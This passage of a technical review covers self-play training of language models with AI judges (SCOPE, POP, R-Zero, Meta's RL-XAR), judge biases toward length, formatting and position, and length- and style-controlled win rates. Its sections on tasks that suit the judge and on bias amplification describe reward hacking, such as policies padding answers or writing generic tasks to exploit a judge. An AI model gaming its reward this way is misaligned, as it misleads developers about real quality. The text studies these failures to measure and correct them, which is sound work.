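| HealthBench, 500 conversations | 26.7 → 29.6 | 40.4 → 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| IFEval | 31.8 → 36.7 | 70.3 → 72.3 |
| ArenaHard | 12.3 → 16.2 | 50.1 → 53.8 |

A program scored IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as word limits, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the other three. All eight scores rose, but the creative-writing gains are only about 1.4 and 1.7 times their standard errors, so either could be due to chance. Supervised training on the proposer's reference answers gave the base model a slightly higher IFEval score, 37.5.

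### SCOPE: a task writer that adapts

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also trains the task writer, called the Challenger. The Challenger starts with a Wikipedia article, makes one to three searches for related material, and writes a task that withholds the facts needed to answer it. The tasks are long-form questions, summaries, plans and formal pieces such as essays. The Solver sees only the task and has to search for the facts. The Judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, writes three to five criteria from the source material. It then marks each answer as meeting or failing each criterion, without seeing the source material again.

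For an article about the cargo ship El Faro, which sank in a hurricane in 2015, the Challenger at first generated questions about which hurricane it was and how many of the crew died. By the third iteration, it generated a question about whether the loss was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure. That question depends on the official investigation, which the Challenger had found by searching.

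The two trained roles have these rewards:

Challenger: 0.5 × format + (1 − 2|ḡ − ½|)

Solver: L × g + 0.5 × format + 0.1 × search

Here g is the share of criteria that an answer meets, and ḡ is its average over eight of the Solver's answers. The second term of the Challenger's reward has the same form as R-Zero's reward but uses rubric scores instead of agreement. The Challenger receives this term only if the Judge finds that the task relates to the document and refers to things a researcher could identify.

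L penalises long answers. It is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens, then falls along a cosine curve to 0.05 at 2,048 tokens. An answer of 1,536 tokens that meets every criterion gets 0.525 for quality, less than the 0.6 for a short answer that meets three of five criteria.

Each iteration trains the Challenger for 20 steps, discards tasks with a ḡ below 0.2 or above 0.8, and trains the Solver for 20 steps. After three iterations, GPT-5.4-mini graded the models on eight open-ended benchmarks. The comparison models trained with GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts, with the same kind of frozen judge but rubrics from stronger models:

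| Model | Average: before, SCOPE, curated | Creative writing: before, SCOPE, curated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4, 34.8, 33.4 | 8.5, 13.9, 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7, 43.1, 41.5 | 24.9, 28.4, 21.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7, 38.5, 39.0 | 14.8, 18.7, 12.8 |

The model's own tasks were about as useful for training as the curated ones. The gains over the untrained models are harder to interpret, because those models hadn't learned SCOPE's format for searching over several turns. For this reason, Kwan and colleagues don't use the untrained model as a baseline when they analyse what the Solver learned. Qwen3-8B gained 5.4 points, 2.0 of them in the first iteration, when it was learning the format.

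The later gains are clearer evidence that adapting the tasks helps. From the first iteration to the third, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 39.7 to 43.1 with the full method, but only to 40.5 when the Challenger stopped training after the first iteration. By the third iteration, the Solver met 71% of the criteria on the frozen Challenger's tasks, compared with about half when the Challenger kept adapting.

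### What the document adds to the judge

A model that cannot recall a fact may still recognise it in an answer when the rubric states it. The document therefore widens the generation-verification gap without requiring a stronger judge. SpyRL also relies on unequal information, but creates it by damaging one writer's input.

Kwan and colleagues describe the judge's advantage with a quantity from information theory:

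I(G; d | q) = H(G | q) − H(G | q, d)

G is the rubric, d the document, q the task, and H a measure of uncertainty. The result measures how much the document reduces uncertainty about the rubric once the task is known. It is zero if the judge would write the same rubrics without the document.

One task in the paper is to summarize the events behind David Tuckman's plans for an arena and a basketball team. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote a criterion about identifying the key events and motivations, which it could have written from the task alone. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote a criterion that required the summary to mention the $125,000 Tuckman paid for the team in 2003, a detail it got from the document.

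Using the smaller model to write the rubrics lowered the average benchmark score by 2.8 points. A 32-billion-parameter rubric writer raised it by only 0.5 points. Changing the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters shifted the average by at most 0.7 points, probably because checking for a stated fact is easy.

But a criterion can depend heavily on the document and still measure quality poorly. If a rubric required an essay about why the ship sank to state the ship's exact tonnage, the formula would count this as useful information, even though few readers would notice if it were left out.

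Huang, Chou and colleagues tested the document's value in POP by removing it from rubric writing. The base model's HealthBench score fell only from 29.6 to about 29. They also had GPT-4o-mini write its own rubrics and re-score the answers. It ranked POP's preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one in 85.1% of pairs when POP's rubric writer had seen the document, and in 82.0% when it hadn't. In a separate check without documents, where GPT-4o-mini applied rubrics written by human experts, it did so in 79.1% of pairs.

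Choosing the best and worst answers seems to matter more than the document. The correlation between POP's full rankings and GPT-4o-mini's was only 0.34 with the document and 0.33 without it, but a ranking is less likely to put the best and worst answers in the wrong order. Training on randomly chosen pairs with different scores gave worse results. GRPO uses every answer in a group, so it might benefit more from a document that improves the whole ranking. SCOPE uses GRPO, but its published experiments don't include a judge without the document. The comparison of rubric writers is only indirect evidence, since a smaller model may write worse rubrics for other reasons.

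### Facts and coverage, but not voice

The gains are consistent with documents helping most with facts and coverage. SCOPE's average gain was 11.1 points on deep research and scholarly questions, 8.4 on planning, 4.3 on creative writing and 3.0 on general help for users. On HealthBench, POP slightly improved the instruction-tuned model's accuracy and completeness but not its communication quality.

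A source document helps a judge less when the task is fiction. In another of POP's examples, the proposer used a publisher's description of a biography of Theodore Roosevelt Jr. to generate a prompt for a 1,000-word scene. The scene is set at the start of the Second World War, and Roosevelt seeks a command from General Omar Bradley, newly appointed Army Chief of Staff. Bradley actually took that post in 1948, four years after Roosevelt died. The rubric's criteria include persuasive leadership, respectful dialogue, character development, a feasible plan for the posting, and a clear introduction, body and conclusion. The last two would suit a report better than a scene, and no criterion covers voice or originality. The preferred scene got full marks on every criterion, including the one requiring exactly 1,000 words, although it has only about 720.

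POP shows a similar weakness on Creative Writing V3, where neither trained model improved on the criteria for unoriginal or amateurish writing. The instruction-tuned model also did not improve on the criteria for weak dialogue, purple prose, or telling instead of showing.

SCOPE's gain in creative writing is harder to explain, because its training tasks included none. The formal writing tasks seem to have helped, since when Kwan and colleagues removed them, Qwen3-8B scored 20.3 on creative writing after training, below the untrained model's 24.9. Practice in organising essays may carry over to stories, as practice in summarising seems to have done for SpyRL. However, no human readers compared the stories in either the POP or SCOPE experiments.

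### Tasks that suit the judge

A Challenger can earn its reward without writing useful tasks. When Kwan and colleagues removed the checks on tasks, the Challenger increasingly wrote generic requests that had little to do with the document but still produced middling scores. After three iterations, Qwen3-8B's average was 37.4, slightly below its starting average.

Removing the length penalty lowered the final average further, to 32.8. The Judge tended to give longer answers higher scores, so the Solver wrote longer answers and cut its reasoning short to make room, until training collapsed. In both experiments, scores stayed close to the full method's through the second iteration and fell sharply in the third, so the problem would not have appeared in a shorter run.

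This happened even though the Judge used a rubric. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples designed to expose biases towards length, formatting and tone, and found that rubrics helped every judge. DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy rose from 36% to 75%, which still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

SCOPE's difficulty reward has another weakness. Suppose every answer to a task meets the same two criteria out of four. Then ḡ is one half and the Challenger gets the full difficulty reward, but the Solver can't learn from the rubric scores because they are all equal. This can't happen with right-or-wrong marking, where an average of one half means half the answers are right and half are wrong. Kwan and colleagues justify the reward by showing that the variance of the scores can't exceed ḡ(1 − ḡ), which is largest when ḡ is one half. But the actual variance can still be zero at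 that point, as it is in this example.

If the Judge marks at random, its marks also average about one half, so the Challenger could earn a high reward for tasks that confuse the Judge. The Solver would then train on noise. The task checks cover whether a request is relevant and identifiable, but they don't test whether the Judge can grade the answers consistently.

### Loss of variety and collapse

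A task writer can also end up writing only a few kinds of request. R-Zero discourages this by grouping similar questions and penalizing those in larger groups more heavily. Removing the penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

Yu and colleagues measured the variety of more general requests with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. A set of 1,000 requests that DeepSeek-V4 wrote without examples scored 12.0, and a set from GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. A pool of 175 example tasks scored 20.0. When the prompt drew on a whole dataset of examples, the score for 1,000 generated requests rose to 29.1. Source documents may help POP and SCOPE in the same way, by introducing subjects the model wouldn't choose by itself. SCOPE also keeps at most one task per document.

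Longer training brings a different problem. R-Zero's gains didn't last, although larger models kept improving for longer:

| Model size | Before | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

One likely cause is errors in the majority answers that R-Zero uses as its answer key. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% by the third, measured against a stronger model's answers. As the questions get harder, the majority is wrong more often, and the Solver learns to repeat those mistakes. Wrong answers probably aren't the whole explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving slightly in the third iteration.

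SCOPE held up better over longer training. When Kwan and colleagues extended Qwen3-8B's training to six iterations, its average rose from 43.1 to 44.8, though the gain per iteration shrank from 2.0 points in the first to 0.4 in the sixth. SCOPE's rubrics come from documents and a frozen Judge, so the Solver's errors don't enter them directly. But six iterations include only 120 steps of Solver training, while the changing criteria in Rubric Curriculum RL kept producing gains past step 1,000.

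*J-Zero* (2026), subtitled "Unified Challenger–Solver–Judge Self-Evolution from Zero Data", evolves the judge along with the challenger and solver instead of freezing it. That could correct some of the judge's blind spots but may create new ones, as happened when SERL developed a preference for the second answer.

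## Do AI judges recognise good writing?

Nearly all the training signals described so far, and most of the measured gains, depend on a language model's judgements of writing. How well those judgements match people's depends on who the readers are and what they read.

### Agreement with readers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies on about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs, the judges picked the same winner as people 79% to 85% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which *Cohen's kappa* removes:

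κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the judge and people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing, and the judges' values ran from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop from percentage agreement to kappa, because with two equally common verdicts, p_e is 0.5 and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so some of the drop may come from judges naming a winner where people saw none.

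On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged much more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.31, but on MT-Bench they scored 0.49 and 0.45. Newer models are far better at spotting a correct answer but only slightly better at predicting which answer people like. People's disagreements with each other limit how high kappa can go on MT-Bench.

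*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two AI judges and paid crowd workers with experts who had rated the same summaries. Both judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, the judges and the crowd workers all did worse than chance. The judges gave much lower marks for fluency than the experts did. The experts rated nearly all the summaries highly for consistency.

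For literature reviews, *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that two AI judges from different companies agreed more than 70% of the time on every quality it measured, even those on which they agreed poorly with experts. The experts agreed with each other on 86% of verdicts about overall usefulness, so usefulness wasn't simply a matter of taste. The study suggests that both judges reward polish and give too little weight to whether the cited papers support the claims, a fault that a held-out judge from another company would not have exposed.

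By contrast, in a smaller test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge agreed with individual experts about research reports 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test used only ten pairs of reports, and the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

The evidence on fiction is thinner. In the screenwriters' test described earlier, leading commercial models matched the professionals' choices only somewhat more often than chance. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used no AI judges, but it shows that "human preference" is an ambiguous target for them, because trained writers and ordinary readers can disagree. In the study, 28 writers from graduate creative-writing programmes and 131 ordinary readers compared human and AI passages with the same content, without knowing which was which. When the AI had only been prompted, the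 writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time, whereas the ordinary readers preferred the AI's. After the AI was fine-tuned on high-quality books, the writers also preferred its passages, in 62% of comparisons.

### Position, length and formatting

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. Norman and colleagues measure it as how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won 69% of the smaller model's comparisons. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again, so repeating the question would not have revealed the bias.

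A judge's position bias can vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs for which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is largest when two outputs are close in quality, as rollouts from one policy usually are.

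*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner for 55.4% of pairs. Ordinary indecision can't produce a rate that high, because a judge that prefers one answer with probability p in either order picks different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%.

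To measure other biases, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, the two answers had identical content, but one used markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. In another, one answer was a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer minus the share on which it chose the other. Norman and colleagues tested the same five models, so the table shows both sets of results. Its first two columns of figures are Soumik's, and the last two come from MT-Bench:

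| Judge | Markdown bias | Length bias | Correlation of length with verdict | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 | 0.045 |

The two measures of length bias conflict. Norman and colleagues conclude that the bias has almost disappeared, but their correlation covers answers that differ in many ways besides length, which can hide a preference for longer answers. Padded copies are a better guide to what a policy will exploit in training, because the policy gets a higher reward for any change that makes the judge prefer its answer, even if the content stays the same.

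Setting aside Llama's similarly strong preference for length, formatting was the largest bias for four of the five judges. Preferring formatted text could be reasonable, since headings help some readers, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges.

Neither answer in these pairs was better, but Yu and colleagues, whose tests of rubrics were described earlier, used pairs in which the worse answer looked more appealing. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer in only 24% of the 50 pairs testing length, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 28% of the 50 testing formatting. Even with rubrics, two models built to supply training rewards averaged 65% across all such pairs, compared with 84% for the best general-purpose model.

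### A preference for familiar text

Researchers have often reported that judges favour their own writing. A simple comparison of scores can't establish this, because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent estimate of quality from the judge's score. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than equally weak answers by another model.

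With such controls, self-preference shrinks and sometimes disappears. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten recent models rate their own and each other's selections. Seven rated their own higher on average, but there was no significant self-preference once the analysis accounted for the selections' quality.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour text from their own model family. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of its support, while judges from other families gave the same answers 54.4%. For Yi, whose answers were much weaker, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families gained 7.6 percentage points with their own judge, and the average gain over four families was 6.7 points.

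Familiarity seems to account for much of the family effect. The team measured how well each judge could predict the answers it read. Judges typically gave each token a probability of about 50% in text from their own family and 25% in other text. Adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

All rollouts from one policy have the same author, so a judge's favouritism towards an author can't affect how it ranks them. But some rollouts will be more predictable than others, and a judge that prefers predictable text will reward those. Over many training updates, this could make unusual phrasing and plots rarer.

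### How training amplifies a bias

A slight preference for lists does limited damage when a judge ranks finished models. In training, each update starts from the result of the last one, so the effect accumulates. Take SPPO's update from earlier, with a step size of 1, and suppose that 10% of the policy's answers use lists and that lists make no difference to quality. If the judge chooses the list in a share w of comparisons with plain text, each round multiplies the odds of writing a list by e^(w − 0.5). Lists then make up 90% of the answers after this many rounds:

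| Judge chooses the list | Rounds until 90% of answers are lists |
|---|---|
| 50% | Never |
| 55% | 88 |
| 57% | 63 |
| 73% | 20 |
| 97% | 10 |

The last two rates are the extremes for the four biased judges in Soumik's human comparison, and 57% is the rate for people. People didn't prefer formatting on 43% of the pairs, but even their mild preference would eventually produce lists almost everywhere. A stronger preference changes the policy faster, but the policy ends up in the same place unless something opposes the preference.

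A KL penalty is one such opposing force. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If a list adds 0.1 to the reward, the share of responses with lists rises from 10% to 23% when β is 0.1, and to 94% when β is 0.02, the value the team used in its own experiment. SERL and Rubric Curriculum RL have no penalty, so nothing in this formula stops the share from rising further.

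Position bias is less dangerous in training than its size suggests, because a policy can't control where its answer appears. If the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, the bias mostly turns close comparisons into ties, which wastes judgments.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and used a reward that penalised each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. In runs without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift.

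The team also proves that scores on a fixed set of texts can't show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far. This is true even if the testers know the true quality of every text, because the policy will write texts that aren't in the set. None of the 30 published corrections in the team's survey came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. To get that evidence, developers would have to train a policy on the corrected reward and then check several features of what it writes.

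### Meta's attempt to teach judges expert taste

In September 2026, Jason Weston, a researcher at Meta, claimed that his team had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). *AI slop* is a common name for fluent but poor machine-written text. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) describes the method, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), in full.

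The team removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, after seeing each pair in both orders. The sample was probably only 52 sections from 13 papers, because the team had a small set of that size and the percentages equal 33 and 44 out of 52. When the judges scored the sections with an ordinary AI-written rubric, the model's section won every time.

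Meta counts these verdicts as mistakes, but it didn't have people compare the published sections with the replacements. The judges disagree with Meta's assumption about which text is better, and that assumption may be wrong for some sections.

It is easier to see why the ordinary rubrics failed. Their instructions required the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey, so the rubrics became checklists of the paper's contents. A model could satisfy them by summarising the whole paper in each section, while human authors lost marks for deliberately leaving details out.

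RL-XAR changes the instructions for writing rubrics, without training the judge:

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge scores the published section and a model's replacement from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program averages the scores and reduces them if the length is wrong.
3. Another model, the optimiser, reads the average scores and the judge's short explanations, starting with the examples where the published text did worst. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap between the published and the model-written text.
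4. The cycle repeats, and the team keeps the best version of the instructions.

The first trial used eight papers for this search and five to check the result. On those five, the average gap moved from −4.2, favouring the model, to +2.76, favouring the published text. This was mainly because the model's average score fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human authors' rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

The new instructions give the most weight to staying within the section's purpose. A single detail that belongs elsewhere caps a criterion's score at 5 out of 10, and leaving details out counts in the writer's favour. This advice targets a real fault but goes rather far. An abstract may report only "broad gains" without exact results, although many readers look for the main number there.

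### The expert texts

The team used different evidence of quality for each kind of text. For fiction, it took novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer Prize winners from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books. The model read about 2,500 words and continued the story for about 300. For encyclopedia writing, the team took Wikipedia articles that editors had rated Good or Featured. For both, it favoured less popular works and dropped passages that a model could recite from memory.

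The team used Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, rather than prizes or editors' judgments to select well-written papers. The model rated the writing in 400 papers, and the team kept the top 13 for learning and testing rubrics. This is awkward because the method starts from the failure of AI judges to recognise expert writing. Ranking human papers against each other may be easier than comparing them with fluent model text, but the team doesn't report a check by human readers.

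Training used many more texts, including 2,244 paper sections and 2,290 story passages from a separate set of books. The rubrics in the main runs were "blind", meaning their writer saw the context but not the expert's version.

### What the trained model gained

GRPO trained Qwen3.5-27B on the rubric scores, with a much larger Qwen model as judge. For papers, the team learned a first set of rubrics, trained the model, learned a second set to expose the trained model's remaining faults, and trained again on both sets. It kept a third set for evaluation. GPT-5.6 then scored the results, with the published sections fixed at 10:

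| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round looks like over-optimisation, because the model overtook the published sections on the rubrics it trained on but fell sharply on the second set and made no progress on the third. The second round reversed that fall, and the model gained 1.2 points on the third set. This gain is the best evidence of improvement here because the model never trained on those rubrics.

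Li, Jin and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts their model first with 9.6, ahead of Claude 5.5 Opus with 9.4. The two tie on the third set. A tie is still a good result for a 27-billion-parameter model, particularly if the third set was again designed to expose its faults.

The model's score for story continuation rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above the 6.8 scored by Claude 5 Opus, the best outside model. This evaluation used a different judge but the same rubrics as training, so it is a weaker test than the third set for papers. The score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The team attributes the small gain to the training judge or the model's limited ability. Missing knowledge may also have held the model back, because it had to write about obscure subjects from little more than a title and a heading.

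People preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. The claim to have solved the problem rests on these 38 judgments. The readers didn't know which model had written each text, and results this lopsided would very rarely occur by chance. But the 18 judgments of paper sections came from the researchers themselves, reading about their own papers. They knew the subject well and knew which faults their method was meant to remove. The paper describes the story test as a preliminary study, also by the authors.

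Both tests used the untrained model as the opponent. Neither included a model trained on ordinary rubrics, so they can't show that the expert texts caused the gain. At the end of September, Novaknown noted that nobody outside Meta had tested the method.

### Quality or authorship?

A rubric that scores human text above model text might have learned to recognise who wrote the text. Li, Jin and colleagues compare their method to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to tell real examples from another network's imitations. The first network uses any clue that separates the two, even if the clue is unrelated to quality.

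The method has some protection against rewarding signs of human authorship instead of quality. The optimiser's instructions call for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and it receives only scores and short explanations, not the texts. The team also checked the rubrics on human papers of different quality. The human versions outscored GPT-5.6's replacements by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. A rubric that detected only human authorship would give all three groups the same advantage.

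This is useful evidence, but AI ratings apparently sorted the papers into the three groups, so it may only show that two AI measures agree. Even the poor papers scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6, which could mean they were still better or the rubrics also reward something typical of human papers.

The second set of rubrics gives more reason for doubt. The team derived them to distinguish published sections from those written by the once-trained Qwen model, and they scored the published sections 10 and the model's 7.0. But they also ranked GPT-5.6, Claude 5.5 Opus and even the untrained Qwen model above the published sections. The rubrics described one model's faults rather than a general standard of expert prose.

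The trained model's style also shows that it didn't simply learn to imitate people. In stories, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the novels, and it went from using too few semicolons to using too many. The rubrics failed to stop these changes. The team then multiplied the reward by a program's measure of how closely 12 such features matched the human passage. Sentences shortened to about 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. This measure directly rewards resemblance to a human author, so the rubric is still needed as a standard of quality.

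The other objection is that human-written text isn't always better than a model's. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three human readers scored 30 Korean essays, and all three gave each of the four AI models a higher average than the students. The creative-writing graduates who came to prefer a fine-tuned model's passages are stronger evidence, because the human authors in that comparison were trained writers. If a model already writes better than the person whose text anchors the rubric, widening the gap in the person's favour teaches the judge to prefer worse writing.

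Meta's answer is to choose the anchors carefully, and its results support this, since poor papers produced only a small gap. Prizes and editors' ratings are a better basis for choosing them than an AI's opinion, but they apply to whole books and articles. A 300-word passage from the middle of a prize-winning novel may be dull, but RL-XAR still treats it as the better text.

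## How can length, format and judge preferences be removed from a measured gain?

A judge's verdict can depend on an answer's length, layout and tone as well as its content. To measure how much of a gain comes from content, an evaluator can statistically correct the win rate after judging. The evaluator can also remove the unwanted differences before judging, either by editing the outputs or by changing what the trained model competes against.

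### Setting the length difference to zero

The best-known correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The AI judge in AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. To estimate what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

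P(m wins on x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

Here m is the evaluated model, b the baseline and x the instruction. The difference θ_m − θ_b is the part of the result that depends only on which model wrote the answer. Δ is the length of m's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Tanh flattens large differences, so a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two counts as 0.96. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others.

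Setting Δ to zero removes the length term:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if it scores 60% against another model, the other model scores 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how far each win rate moved between the two prompts:

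| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt is the baseline and so scores 50%, which means the length correction removed nearly all of its gain from writing more. The correction had less effect on the older GPT-4, whose range only fell from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since concise answers may leave out things the judge wanted. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length requested in the prompt. A length-controlled gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence of better content.

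In SERL, the self-judging method of Ou and colleagues, length control cut the gain on AlpacaEval from 14.8 points to 7.5, even though the average answer had become slightly shorter. This can happen because the regression fits φ separately for each model, so it can deduct more from the trained model if that model tended to win where its answers were longer. The judge may have been rewarding padding on those prompts, or the model may have written more where it had more to add.

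### Adding format and tone

The same approach works for other features. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to that model: the number of tokens, markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that A beats B becomes

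σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β terms are the models' strengths, and each γ is the weight of one feature. Each z starts as (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount), which the team then rescales. A 520-token answer against a 500-token one gives 0.02, while a 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33. Unlike the AlpacaEval correction, this one uses the same weights for every model.

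In LMSYS's regression with all four features, length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaled features are in standard deviations, a lead of one standard deviation in length turns an even match into a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight on lists then includes some of length's effect. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

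Other features can still affect the corrected ranking. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji count and tone to the correction, using a Gemini model to classify tone on five levels. This lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7 in the ranking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked a model to make fun of them. For those requests, a harsh tone is part of a good answer, and correcting for tone penalises it.

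Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as extra features in a Bradley-Terry model, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking stopped using style control by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ongoing chats. It added one feature to correct for a preference for the answer on the left and another to correct for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

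Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that controls for length, markdown and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. People also preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. The choice of features mattered a good deal, as OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th when the regression controlled only for markdown but was back in 9th when it controlled for all three.

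### A 70% win rate, corrected

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A trained model and its starting model answer 1,000 prompts, and a judge prefers the trained model's answer 700 times:

| Trained model's answer, compared with the other | Pairs | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length and formatting | 350 | 210 | 60% |
| Longer | 200 | 146 | 73% |
| More formatted | 150 | 103 | 69% |
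| Longer and more formatted | 300 | 241 | 80% |

A logistic regression on these results gives

log-odds of a win = 0.40 + 0.60 × longer + 0.40 × more formatted

where each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. With length alone in the regression, the corrected win rate would be 63%. With both features set to zero, it is σ(0.40), or 60%, so half of the lead over 50% has gone.

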